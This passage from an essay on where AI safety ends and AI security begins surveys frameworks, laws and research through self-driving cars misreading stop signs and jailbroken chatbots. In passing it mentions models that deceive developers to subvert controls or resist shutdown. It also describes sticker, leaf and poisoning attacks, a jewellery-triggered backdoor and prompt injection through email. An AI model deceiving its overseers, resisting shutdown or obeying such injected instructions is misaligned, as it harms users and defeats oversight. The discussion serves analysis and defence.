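- a command that comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- a command that continues for too long or ends too soon

An STPA-Sec analysis looks much like an ordinary safety analysis until the fourth step, when the team first asks what could cause each of these commands. Unlike in an ordinary safety analysis, the team includes deliberate causes in its list.

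| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not brake | Snow covers part of the sign | Someone puts stickers on the sign |
| The software speeds up, as if it had read a speed limit | A tired worker mislabelled stop signs in the training data | Someone poisoned the training data |
| The software brakes too late | An overgrown hedge hides the sign until the car is close | Someone hangs a banner in front of the sign |
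| The software releases the brake too soon | A faulty sensor reports that the car has stopped | An intruder sends a false report that the car has stopped |

A correct command can also fail to take effect, because the brakes have worn out or because an intruder blocks the message to them.

The two causes in each row produce the same command, so a single measure may deal with both. The designers could store a map of stop signs in the car and make it slow down whenever the map and the camera disagree. That would help against snow, stickers and theft of the whole sign. A team looking only for adversarial examples might never consider theft. The MIT slides list procedures and social controls, such as regulation and insurance, as other ways to enforce a constraint. For example, the road authority could inspect signs after storms and reports of vandalism.

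The map doesn't help if an attacker can change it too. Finding out whether an attacker can do so requires a threat model, and the four steps give little guidance on writing one. A team of safety engineers could easily fill in the middle column of the table and leave the right-hand column half empty. If the team had listed noise but not Eve as a cause of false messages, it would have given Alice a checksum, which Eve could forge. STPA-Sec therefore still depends on security expertise, and Young and Leveson intended it for a group that includes security specialists as well as people who know and operate the system.

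The method also gives no figure for the risk that remains. It treats a state as hazardous whether it leads to a loss every week or once a century, so the team needs other evidence to decide whether the risk is tolerable. The method does give everybody one diagram and one list of constraints. Separate safety and security teams may ask for incompatible designs, as with the lock on the fire door, and discover the conflict only when changes have become expensive.

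### Adversaries and unusual situations

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a prominent machine learning research agenda, used the broad sense of safety five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had set security aside. It described robustness as resilience to "adversaries, unusual situations, and Black Swan events", where a black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the earlier paper.

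The unusual situations include stop signs that a car should disregard, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and colleagues also criticised the habit of studying only attacks that make tiny alterations to an image. Someone who writes malicious software has no reason to make it look almost identical to an innocent program, as long as it gets past the detector. They suggested that research on attacks and research on unusual situations might merge, because a system that withstands the worst attacks may also cope better with the worst chance events, but they did not test this.

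Their other research problems also cover both accidents and attacks. An anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual inputs, could warn operators of a hazard or catch a new kind of misuse. Researchers who look for hidden functions in a model might find an ability that nobody planned, or a backdoor. In their example of a backdoor, a face-recognition system that controls access to a building lets in an attacker who wears a particular piece of jewellery.

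Hendrycks and colleagues argued for starting safety work early, and their reasons apply to attacks too. They cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The internet's designers gave little thought to safety or security, and decades of patches have not fixed the resulting problems. If a car maker's security team joins after the safety team has chosen the car's sensors, it may be too late to add one that the stickers would not have fooled.

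### The International AI Safety Reports

Governments used "safety" broadly at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Their declaration named misuse and cybersecurity among the safety risks of the most advanced AI, along with problems of control. The summit also led to a series of scientific reports, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help produce.

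The first full *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, defined the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Its examples were giving users dangerous information, "being used for nefarious purposes" and costly malfunctions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes the causes of harm, defining safety as the property of "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions".

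The definition of robustness changed in the same direction. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defined it as the property of behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. The 2026 edition keeps this definition and adds that robustness includes "withstanding deliberate attempts by malicious users to make the system act harmfully". Resisting jailbreaks is therefore now part of robustness, and so part of behaving safely.

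Both reports define security separately and fairly narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The broad sense of safety can therefore be used alongside a separate term for security, and the two overlap where such interference would lead to harm.

Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it does not fit this definition well, because that person is not using the car. But they define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, whatever the reason. On a plain reading, the car's error is a malfunction that somebody provoked, so it falls under safety. The same is true when an AI assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an email, since its owner never wanted it to.

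The definition requires harm to be unlikely but sets no standard for how unlikely, whereas Guide 51 refers to the risk that society tolerates. The 2026 report's glossary defines tolerance separately, as the level of risk that a person or organisation is willing to take on, which may be very different from the level that society tolerates.

### China's framework and the word *anquan*

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* was published in Chinese and English in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* attributes it to TC260, China's national technical committee on cybersecurity. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so in Chinese it is hardly surprising that a cybersecurity committee wrote about safety. For example, the Chinese title of a draft standard on training data uses *anquan* twice. *National Standard of the People's Republic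 of China*, the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), translates the first use as part of "Cybersecurity Technology" and the second as part of "Safety Specifications".

TC260 chose to include deliberate harm in its framework. It could have explicitly excluded such harm in Chinese, so the vocabulary alone does not explain the framework's breadth.

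Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0. The risks include terrorists learning about chemical weapons from a chatbot, criminals training malicious models from freely available ones, flaws spreading from one model to others built on it, and people losing control of advanced systems. TC260 divides the risks into five levels of seriousness, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and on what scale. An attacker's intention is not a factor, so a system that controls a power grid would score high on use whether the main worry was a storm or sabotage.

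The framework is not binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become technical standards fairly quickly. They base this on the first edition, from 2024, which led within four months to a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out.

### Jailbreaks and stolen weights in two sets of rules

European rules now classify some attacks as a cybersecurity matter and others as a safety matter. Article 15 of the EU AI Act puts adversarial examples and data poisoning under cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties, and Gardhouse and colleagues describe the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as voluntary guidance on how to meet them. In the Code's chapter on safety and security, providers who sign it undertake to put in place safety mitigations that are robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure,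 such as jailbreaking.

The Code's separate commitment on security mitigations requires providers to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that define the model) from unauthorised access, release and theft. This protection is also meant to prevent harm, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything, and the provider can do nothing about it afterwards. The Code therefore assigns different work to safety and security, but both serve to keep the same large-scale risks acceptable.

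Nolte and colleagues placed jailbreaks nearer to cybersecurity in their reading of Article 15, but a provider following the Code will record its work on jailbreaks under safety. A company whose chatbot is also part of a high-risk system may have to describe the same defence under both safety and cybersecurity.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, goes further in combining the two. It defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Under such a rule, the thief who copied a car's model in the earlier example would have caused a safety incident only if somebody was hurt as a result.

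*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) discusses another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer. Such deception counts as a critical safety incident if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. No outsider has to be involved. The law therefore puts a break-in and a model's own misconduct in the same category, because the break-in leads to harm and the misconduct reveals a danger.

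### Whether the broad sense covers too much

The main objection to this view is that a definition of safety covering every harm gives no guidance. Fearnley and Habli's worry about concept creep applies here, and China's framework is a possible example. Sheehan and Singer say a key question is how the Communist Party will rank the framework's nearly thirty risks. So far, controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and other concerns have mattered less. If a long list of risks has no order of priority, those in power can act on whichever ones suit them and describe that as safety.

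The broad sense of safety includes more causes of harm without adding kinds of harm. An organisation can include more causes while covering fewer kinds of harm, as the International AI Safety Report did between 2025 and 2026. It expanded its definition of robustness to include attackers, but dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from its scope to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI. Analysts using STPA-Sec similarly start with a short list of losses and look only for causes of those losses.

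"Harm from any cause" needs a limit. A murderer can use a kitchen knife, but people don't call the knife unsafe for that reason. Guide 51 treats such cases as tolerable risk, since society accepts sharp knives knowing that people sometimes misuse them. For AI, the 2026 report's glossary defines marginal risk as how much a model adds to the danger already posed by other models and technologies. A jailbreak that extracts a recipe printed in any chemistry textbook adds very little, while one that gets the model to guide a novice through steps no book explains could add a lot. The broad sense of safety therefore gives a reason to treat these two attacks differently.

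The objection also holds that attacks will crowd out ordinary accidents, because attacks are more newsworthy than accidents in fog and work on them has no obvious end. Singhal points out that safety work can stop when society tolerates the remaining risk, although circumstances may later change. Security work against an adversary who adapts has no such stopping point, so the system's owner must decide what level of risk to accept. A team responsible for both could spend years working on new arrangements of stickers on road signs while cars kept misreading signs in the snow.

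Suppose that snow causes fifty collisions a year and stickers cause one, all equally serious, and that a year's work would prevent half of either. A manager who counts collisions from any cause will assign the team to snow. A separate security department with its own budget will probably spend the year on stickers, because stickers are its job. Under the broad sense, work on attacks can also stop, at least in principle, once the harm they cause is tolerable by the same test applied to other causes. A manager can still record the causes separately, as Lin and colleagues wanted, and compare the totals.

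This reply depends on accurate figures. Fifty and one were invented for convenience, and a real manager may have years of records on snow but nothing reliable on stickers. It also matters who decides what is tolerable. Singhal objects that AI companies now set their own thresholds and call the result safety, although society has never agreed to the remaining risk. A broad definition does not solve this problem, but it makes the question harder to avoid, because a company has to show that the harm is tolerable, not merely that its model stayed within the company's own limits.

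Some evidence points to crowding out, but not all of it counts against the broad sense. The NSF workshop criticised researchers who had narrowed safety to resistance to altered inputs, which is not the broad sense. Singhal notes that when the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, it also refocused the institute on national security and crime. That looks more like a real shift of priorities, although the institute still helps provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition discusses malfunctions alongside malicious use.

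## The view that the line depends on what is being protected

The remaining way to separate safety from security is by what needs protecting. Safety protects people and their surroundings from the system, while security protects the system from outsiders who want to damage or exploit it. A car needs both kinds of protection, so its makers have to assess it for both.

Qi and colleagues give the fullest account of this view. They describe how the two professions have worked in the past, without trying to settle which definition of "AI safety" is correct. They argue that anyone who manages AI risks has to pursue both sets of aims, whatever the labels. The table applies their division to some familiar cases.

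| Event | Does it endanger anyone outside the system? | Has an outsider broken something about the system that needs protecting? |
|---|---|---|
| Snow makes a car misread a stop sign | Yes | No |
| Stickers make a car misread a stop sign | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies the car's model and sells it | No | Yes |
| A chatbot gives dangerous instructions in answer to a plain request | Yes | No |
| A jailbreak gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot | Yes | Yes |
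| A jailbreak gets useless instructions out of a chatbot | No | Yes |

On this view, disguising a dangerous request adds a security failure, and the safety failure remains. This avoids an odd result of the scheme that Lin and colleagues proposed, in which the disguise turned the safety failure into a security failure.

The right-hand column can also include attacks that arguably do some good. In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen discuss people who wear spectacle frames printed to confuse facial recognition cameras in public places. The camera operator sees an attack, but the wearer may only be defending their privacy. Their other example is Nightshade, a tool that artists can use to poison the training data of image generators whose makers copy pictures without permission. Tuovinen and Halunen explain that companies traditionally think of security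 as protecting their own assets, while ethics guidelines treat it as a duty to the people a system affects. A system can be secure in the first sense and still be bad for the public.

### Four differences between the fields

Qi and colleagues describe four differences between the fields. The first is what each field protects. The others are the threat model, how each frames its problems, and governance and liability.

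Threat models usually link security with adversaries and safety with accidents. Qi and colleagues don't treat this as a strict rule, because adversaries are becoming a bigger part of safety work. They also admit that it can be hard to say who counts as an adversary. Some people feed a chatbot provocative messages out of curiosity or for fun, as Twitter users did in 2016 with Microsoft's Tay, which soon began posting hate speech.

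Proponents of this view recommend judging a safeguard separately under each threat model. Refusal training, for example, reduces the harm that chatbots do when nobody is attacking them, but jailbreaks get past it, and critics sometimes conclude that it is worthless. A fair report would give both results. The industry consortium MLCommons has built paired tests of this kind, which use plain requests and the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks.

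Safety engineering focuses on average-case error and security research on worst-case error, so their standards of proof differ. Security researchers tend to reject a defence once someone finds a single attack that reliably beats it, whereas a safety engineer may accept a measure that prevents most accidents.

Governments and companies often manage safety and security separately. In aviation, safety work includes maintenance standards and flight procedures, while security work includes screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors, and each needs its own experts. Qi and colleagues also note that medical device manufacturers in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. This is good evidence that rules should name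 both aims, since a general duty to manage risk had evidently left attacks out.

Their evidence about AI companies is weaker. They searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. A report can discuss attacks without using the word "security", so the count mostly shows which word the company preferred.

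Whether a failure is labelled a safety failure or a security failure may also affect who pays for the harm. Under US law, a company that releases a model with no safeguards could be liable if the model causes harm. If the company followed best practice and a user bypassed the safeguards, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled standard for defending against such attacks. Qi and colleagues stress that the law here is unclear. Still, a company facing a lawsuit has a reason to call a failure a security breach, and that label is less useful as an excuse if the same event can also count as a safety failure.

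### A jailbreak that does no harm

Some critics think researchers worry too much about jailbreaks. In a typical demonstration, a researcher gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. The critics point out that the explanation is too naive to help anyone build one, and they see no safety problem if nobody is in danger.

Qi and colleagues reply that the jailbreak is still a security failure, because an outsider has stopped the system from refusing requests its makers meant it to refuse. Someone who disables a smoke detector has likewise broken something important, even if there is no fire that night. Researchers can therefore study how attackers break refusals, and how to stop them, without first showing that today's answers are dangerous. Qi and colleagues expect the possible harm to grow as models become more powerful, so they want working defences before a broken refusal has serious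 consequences.

This is a persuasive case for research if what researchers learn from weak models carries over to stronger ones. It is less persuasive as a guide to which failures a company should fix. A child who tricks a homework assistant into writing a rude limerick has also broken a safeguard, and the security argument alone gives no reason to care less about that than about the bomb. To rank the two, the company has to ask what each safeguard is meant to prevent, which is a question about safety. Tuovinen and Halunen mention the more radical objection that malicious use may be part of the nature of a general-purpose tool, in which case the safeguards are arbitrary limits on what it does, and getting round them exploits no vulnerability.

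### Whether developers' safety frameworks deliver security

The smoke detector example shows that a safeguard can fail without anybody being hurt. People can also get hurt while every safeguard works as its makers intended, and this possibility is central to Singhal's November 2026 criticism of AI companies' frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, developers of advanced models set thresholds for what their models can do and promise certain safeguards once a model crosses one. Singhal concludes that the frameworks deliver security and that developers wrongly call it safety.

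Singhal takes the meaning of safety from Guide 51 and from Leveson, who treats it as a property of a whole system, never of a single part. The meaning of security comes from a computing textbook. There, a policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state, and a security mechanism is whatever enforces the policy. Singhal then contrasts the two in three ways:

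- **Reference.** Engineers measure safety against the risk that society tolerates, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes.
- **Scope.** Safety concerns the whole system, including the people who use it and their foreseeable misuse. Security concerns a boundary, often around a single component.
- **End state.** Safety work has a natural stopping point, as noted earlier, and security work does not.

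One of Singhal's examples is a gun in a locked safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure because nobody unauthorised can use it. Whether people are safe from gunfire depends on laws, training and customs, and on what the owner does after opening the safe.

The passages Singhal quotes from the frameworks support the first contrast well. Meta promises to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. Anthropic sets, and sometimes revises, the capability levels at which its policy requires new safeguards. Outsiders have some influence, since Meta consults external specialists about possible catastrophes and California requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks. But a law requiring a company to follow its own threshold doesn't show that the public would accept that threshold.

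The second contrast fits the frameworks less well. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down, and OpenAI's covers models that might undermine their safeguards. These passages concern a boundary around the model. But the frameworks also cover models helping with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where the people at risk are outside the system, so preventing that help is safety work by Qi and colleagues' division. Singhal answers that developers still measure these risks by what the model can do and how tightly they contain it, so they never find out how much danger the deployed system creates. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't change whom the safeguards are meant to protect.

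On the third contrast, the frameworks look more like safety than Singhal allows. The process has a stopping point, because a developer goes ahead with the model once it judges its safeguards sufficient. Singhal counts the process as security because the developer chooses that point. By that reasoning, a carmaker that set its own acceptable number of collisions would be doing security work. It would be more natural to say the carmaker was doing safety work without the authority to decide what was acceptable.

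Much of the conclusion therefore depends on Singhal's definition of security, which doesn't require an attacker. A model that deceives its developer unprompted commits a breach in Singhal's sense, but not in Qi and colleagues' sense, because no malicious outsider is involved. Singhal says that the contrasts fit these particular frameworks and aren't fixed borders between disciplines, and that the argument is about definitions and doesn't settle how well the safeguards work. The argument still supports a narrower point that is important for anyone reading a company's safety report. Showing that a model stays within its developer's limits doesn't show that its risk is tolerable, and restricting its tools can reduce the danger without proving that the remaining danger is acceptable.

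### Two labels in official documents

Official bodies often use both "safety" and "security" and ask organisations to attend to both. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, as Tuovinen and Halunen quote it, links safety with avoiding "unwanted harms" and security with avoiding "vulnerabilities to attack".

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US agency's AI Risk Management Framework, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not lead, "under defined conditions", to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. It lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft as common security concerns under "secure and resilient".

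The two headings don't separate accidents from attacks, though. NIST defines resilience as the ability to withstand unexpected events or changes in a system's environment, which would include snow. Whether a car that misreads a sign with stickers is "safe" depends on the conditions someone has defined. If those conditions include only clean signs, the car can pass as safe, and the misreading counts only as a security problem. NIST warns that addressing the characteristics one by one won't make a system trustworthy, and that trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest of them. The framework is under revision, so the headings may change.

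IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually known as TR 63069, explains to factory engineers how to apply the functional safety standard IEC 61508 alongside IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Specialists in each field keep their own standard and risk assessment. TR 63069 places both assessments within a higher-level risk assessment and includes guidance on trade-offs between them, which is where a dispute like the one over the fire door lock ought to come up. It also lists terms that the two fields define differently.

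Coordination of this kind works only if each side can rely on the other's analysis. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, criticises two of the main concepts in TR 63069, considering its notion of a "security environment" too strong and its method of analysing threats incomplete. If safety engineers assume that security measures are keeping intruders out, but the threat analysis has missed a way in, their calculations will be wrong without their knowing it.

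### The renaming of the UK institute

The British government began with definitions much like Qi and colleagues'. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental". It defined AI security as protecting AI models and systems from attacks by malicious actors. Both were within the institute's scope.

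On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

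In the 2023 definitions, "security" meant protecting AI systems from attackers, but in the 2025 announcement it meant protecting the country. A person may ask a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon without damaging the chatbot, and the 2023 document would have put that under safety, as a deliberate harm. TechRadar's headline, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, interpreted the change as a move into a much narrower field. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts disagree about what AI safety means but agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, which is not how the government used the term.

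In defence of the institute's new name, Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name better reflected the team's essential remit and the priorities it had always had. Kyle added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both.

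This account is right about attacks and accidents, which both stayed in scope, but not about bias. In 2023, the UK government listed four priorities for the institute's early tests. One of them, societal impacts, included biased outputs and discrimination, so the institute dropped a kind of harm, however much of its work that had been. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, criticised this in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, warning that a range of harms might go unaddressed and that it was unclear who else would deal with them. Kyle told Parliament that other parts of the department were working on bias.

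Khlaaf, in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, welcomed the prospect that the institute would examine the use of advanced models in defence, where attackers might extract sensitive training data. But Khlaaf feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to these systems being approved too early, and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic in the same press release that announced the institute's new name. Bhatti, by contrast, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, thought there was already too much focus on risk and wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people adopt AI.

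The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* argued that the name was not worth debating as long as an institute covered both misuse and technical failures. It compared looking only at misuse to worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring the condition of the airplane. Coverage of both seems the most useful test of the renaming, and the AI Security Institute passes it, at least in its stated mission. The institute now describes that mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI, without using the word "safety" or "security" outside its own name.

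### One failure, counted twice

Sorting problems by what needs protecting works best when the protected thing is clearly separate from the people at risk, as with the stolen car model and the snowy sign. A chatbot's refusal training is harder to classify because security specialists protect it from attackers, and it also protects the public from the chatbot. When a jailbreak gets the chatbot to give dangerous instructions, that reply is both a security breach and a safety failure.

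This can distort a company's figures. Suppose testers record 60 safety failures and 50 security failures in a chatbot, and 30 of these are jailbreaks that appear in both lists. The number of separate failures is

$$N = N_{\text{safety}} + N_{\text{security}} - N_{\text{both}} = 60 + 50 - 30 = 80$$

A reader who adds the two totals will think there were 110 failures. If the company then blocks all 30 jailbreaks, each list gets shorter by 30, and the company can report 60 fewer failures after fixing only 30.

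A defender of this view can reply that counting a failure twice is better than not counting it at all. Two narrowly defined teams could both miss the fraud committed with a jailbroken chatbot. Under this view it appears in both lists, because it has a victim outside the system and the fraudster got past a safeguard. A company can remove duplicates by giving each incident one record with a box for each kind of failure, but it can't recover an incident that nobody wrote down. The EU's Code of Practice avoids the duplication by putting jailbreaks under safety alone, which leaves no obvious place for a jailbreak that yields only useless answers.

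Even with careful bookkeeping, safety and security work are harder to separate for a chatbot than for a chemical plant. A plant's emergency shutdown protects the neighbours and itself needs protection from intruders, but it is usually a separate piece of equipment, so engineers can put a better lock on it without changing when it shuts the plant down. A chatbot's refusals also protect people and need protection from attack, but they come from the same parameters as its other answers. If the security team trains the model to resist more jailbreaks, the training may also change how the model answers ordinary users, so the safety team has to test it again.

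## Can an attack be told from an accident by looking at the input?

Anyone who treats attacks as a matter for security rather than safety needs a way to tell them from accidents. When a car misreads a stop sign or a chatbot answers a dangerous question, often the only evidence at that moment is the input, such as the camera's picture or the user's text. Sometimes that is enough. For example, four neat rectangles of vinyl on a stop sign must have been put there deliberately. But many inputs that cause failures could have arisen by chance or by design, and the mathematics of image classifiers gives a reason to expect this.

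### Random noise and the nearest mistake

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of error in image classifiers. Some come from random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Others come from adversarial examples, which somebody makes by searching for a tiny alteration that produces a wrong answer.

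A computer stores a colour picture as a list of $n$ numbers, so each picture is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions. The distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance between their points. Suppose the model gets a picture $x$ right, and the boundary between right and wrong answers near $x$ is flat and at distance $d$. Let $w$ be an arrow of length 1 pointing from $x$ straight at the boundary. If $z$ is a change to the picture, then $w \cdot z$ is how far $z$ moves the picture towards the boundary, and the model makes a mistake when $w \cdot z \geq d$.

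Now let $z$ be random noise, with each of its $n$ numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Because $w$ has length 1, $w \cdot z$ also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is. The error rate in noise is therefore

$$\mu = P(w \cdot z \geq d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

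$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The noise as a whole moves the picture much further than this, by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, because its squared length is a sum of $n$ terms that average $\sigma^2$ each.

Suppose the noise is 0.1 per pixel value and the model gets 1 percent of noisy pictures wrong. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, the nearest mistake is about $0.1 \times 2.33$, or 0.23, from the original picture. A picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so a typical noisy version is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 39, from the original. An attacker can thus cause a mistake with a change about 167 times smaller than noise that the model handles correctly 99 percent of the time. Spread evenly over the picture, the attacker's change would alter each value by about 0.0006.

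An attacker moves the picture straight toward the boundary where the model starts making mistakes. Random noise spreads over all 150,528 dimensions, and hardly any of it pushes the picture in that direction. The same boundary accounts for both kinds of mistake, so there is no need to assume a separate flaw that only attackers can reach. Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through the space of pictures. In one slice, a mistake found with noise and a mistake found by an attack lay in the same connected region, and differed only in that the attacker's was closer to the original picture. An investigator who has only the altered picture can't measure that distance.

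Real boundaries are curved, however. Most of the pictures that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the prediction for a flat boundary, but a photograph of a panda did not. From the rate at which noise turned the panda into a "miniature poodle", the formula predicted that the nearest mistake would be 0.246 away. An attack found one at 0.189, and another attack, which could aim for any wrong answer, found one at 0.024. A low error rate in noise therefore doesn't guarantee that the nearest mistake is far away. The formula also failed for a model of handwritten digits that had become more resistant to small alterations but no better at handling noise.

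One of their results holds for a boundary of any shape. If noise causes mistakes at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a mistake, but the result doesn't cover clean pictures. Neither result applies much to the stickers, which change a few pixels by a lot, or to snow, which doesn't alter each pixel independently. The mathematics makes it plausible that accidents and attacks result from the same weaknesses, but doesn't prove it for road signs.

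Ford and colleagues also found an accident that looked very much like an attack. The public files for a standard test of noisy pictures were compressed JPEGs, and the compression had changed the pictures in ways that people can barely see. On one type of noise, a classifier scored 57 percent on the uncompressed versions but only 10 percent on the compressed ones. In one case, compression changed its answer from "space shuttle" to "submarine".

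### Photographs that nobody altered

Classifiers also fail on ordinary photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs into a test called ImageNet-A. They downloaded pictures of familiar things from public websites and removed those that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, classified correctly. Of 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, 8,925 remained. The researchers cut these to 1,452 to get a variety of errors, then picked 80 by hand in which the dragonfly was clear.

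The full collection also fooled classifiers that had not been used to select the pictures. One of them, DenseNet-121, got about 2 percent of the pictures right, while the researchers estimated that people would get about 90 percent right. Many mistakes came from associations in the training data, such as snow with shovels. Classifiers labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

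These photographs fit the phrase "adversarial examples of natural origin" in the technical report TR 5469, except that people chose them. Choosing them resembles an attack, because it involves searching a large set for the worst inputs. But the selection leaves no trace in any single photograph. If a hostile person picked a dragonfly picture from a website to fool a classifier, it would be the same file that a hiker had uploaded.

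ImageNet-A is no longer a hard test for current models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports a model that classifies 92.6 percent of the dataset's photographs correctly, slightly above the estimate for people. The photographs haven't changed since 2019, so the same picture can be an adversarial example for one model and easy for another. Whether it is an adversarial example therefore depends on the model as well as the picture.

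Newer models still fail on easy inputs, though much less often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions, each of which at least one model had got wrong. More than half include pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a scene that have no steam rising from them. The five best of eighteen models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual human volunteers scored 90.8 percent on the original questions, from which the researchers made variants.

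Kelly and colleagues arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and measured how reliably a model answered all four correctly, four times each. The average for the five best models fell to 85.8 percent on this measure. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. A model can therefore fail on a question it has just answered correctly, even when nobody has changed the text or the image.

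### Stickers, leaves and the moon

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The classifier misread it this way in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had built the classifier themselves and knew its parameters. It also misclassified 9 percent of ordinary test signs, which no one had altered.

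The researchers designed the stickers to look like graffiti, and their paper shows the stickered sign beside a photograph of a stop sign with real graffiti. The comparison also makes it harder to separate attacks from accidents by intent. People spray graffiti on purpose, but usually without thinking of cars that read signs. If the graffiti makes a car miss the sign, the failure is an accident even though someone altered the sign deliberately.

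Etim (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, used leaves because they give an attacker "plausible deniability". A leaf on a sign might have blown there from a nearby tree, so even somebody who inspects the sign in person may not be able to tell whether it was an attack. A program tried pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves in many positions on photographs of five signs, and found a misreading for ten of the fifteen pairs of sign and leaf. Only the maple leaf worked on the stop sign, and none worked on the yield sign. The leaves were digital and could cover up to half of a sign, so the experiment doesn't establish how often real leaves cause misreadings.

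Both experiments used small research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models that were on sale. The attacks had no effect in twenty-eight of thirty test combinations, although an attack that did work could succeed every time. A likely reason is that the software in these cars stores each sign it recognises until the car has passed it.

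A simple calculation shows why storage makes such a difference. Suppose the software gets $k$ independent chances to read a sign, and an attack fools it each time with probability $p$. To hide the sign, the attack has to succeed at every chance, while a false sign has to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^k \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Over 20 frames, an attack that works on 84.8 percent of frames hides the sign only about 4 percent of the time. A lookalike that is misread as a sign on 5 percent of frames will register as one about 64 percent of the time. Successive frames are not independent, so the true figures would differ, but the storage makes sticker attacks less likely to succeed and lookalikes more likely to register.

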